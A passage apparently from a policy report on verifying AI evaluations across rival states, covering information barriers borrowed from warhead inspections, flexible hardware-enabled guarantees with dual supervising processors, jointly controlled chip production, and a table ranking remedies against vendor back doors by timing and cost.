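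In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then at Princeton University, built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Nobody designing a chip at that time could have planned a back door for this use, and the 6502's few thousand transistors are large enough to examine under a microscope. A 1970s processor could never run a modern AI model, but AI evaluators could use simple, old hardware for smaller jobs, such as checking signatures or limiting how much data leaves the room. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a day, copying a trillion-byte model would take too long to be useful, whatever the chips inside the room were doing.

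Information barriers have worked in demonstrations, but no arms control treaty has yet relied on one to verify warheads. Rival states needed years of joint laboratory work to get as far as demonstrations, even though the devices were far simpler than an AI server.

### Chips under joint control

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, apply the nuclear approach to AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a sealed, tamper-proof box that holds each powerful AI chip together with a small supervising processor. The processor watches the chip's instructions and data, and can prove what the chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building this into new chips or adding it to existing ones. One option adapts the network card that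 connects a chip to its neighbours.

When rival blocs cannot agree on a single design, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing all data through two supervising processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Unlike the two-vendor test in the worked sum, this arrangement guards one copy of the weights twice, so a back door in one processor is useless unless the other lets the data through. It can help protect confidentiality as well as integrity. Countries outside both blocs can also trust the device if they believe the blocs are not colluding.

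The box must also resist tampering by both blocs, since whoever opens it can interfere with the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several boxes from different blocs. Alternatively, each bloc could make the boxes for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. They reject having each bloc make the other's supervising processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in them that let it restrict its rival's chips. To illustrate the added cost, they use an example in which security measures rise from 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a chip.

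A joint body would also oversee production, with staff from each major bloc in the factories and a different party testing the chips. It would need to control updates too. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus or a large majority to approve them, with basic fallback rules for when members disagree. This resembles the divided signing key and shares its weakness, which is that members can block a necessary change.

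Nobody has deployed a flexHEG, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that they are technically challenging. According to Ansari, the designers said that early versions might have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. He adds that nobody has yet measured how much a chip slows down when a supervisor handles all its data. The proposal is the most complete answer to one state's control of the vendor, because no single state would control the signer, the factory or the updates. It also requires the most from governments, which would have to cooperate closely on chip production before they had the verification meant to make cooperation safe.

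### What could start now

The table ranks the remedies by how soon a relying party could use them. The timings are rough judgements based on the work involved.

| Timing | Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Own or neutral hosting, with recorded chip keys | Attacks by an American cloud operator; most uses of a false certificate | The vendor's firmware and stored secrets; the host state | A server, a room and guards |
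| Now | Two vendors confirm one result | A false result from either vendor alone | Orders to both; more ways to leak weights | Two runs |
| Now, for small secrets | Splitting a secret between makers | Theft through any one maker | Orders to all of them; the failure of any one stops recovery | Low for keys, prohibitive for large models |
| One to three years | Public logs and outside co-signers | Secret certificates and firmware | Stored chip secrets; subtle flaws | Vendor cooperation and reviewers |
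| From 2027 for Arm, later for RISC-V | Enclaves from other countries | Orders to American processor vendors | The new vendor's state; NVIDIA; embargoes | New hardware and checking software |
| Several years | Open roots of trust and divided signing keys | Hidden behaviour in the signing hardware; forgery by one state | The rest of the chip; vetoes | New chips and a treaty-like agreement |
| Several years | Random destructive inspection | Large numbers of altered chips | A single altered chip; copied keys | Laboratories and sacrificed chips |
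| Perhaps a decade | Jointly controlled chips | Most secret action by one state | Collusion between blocs; hidden data centres | A rival-state programme to design and build them |

Hygon processors already exist, but the table leaves them out of the first rows because a foreign buyer would gain little from them except a second opinion. The table's order also assumes that American vendors will cooperate with certificate logging. They have a commercial reason to do so if enough large customers refuse unlogged certificates. The public AI safety institutes could also jointly ask for logging as a condition of accepting results.

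Of the four arrangements for sharing models and tests, the remedies available now help most when a foreign evaluator tests an American model, because the evaluator can host the server and keep its questions at home. They help least when a foreign developer has a strong secret model, because a second vendor adds risk and a neutral room still contains American chips. That developer can instead invite the evaluators to work on its machines in its own building. The evaluators would then need their own evidence that the developer was running the right model, which an enclave signed in the developer's home country could not provide by itself.
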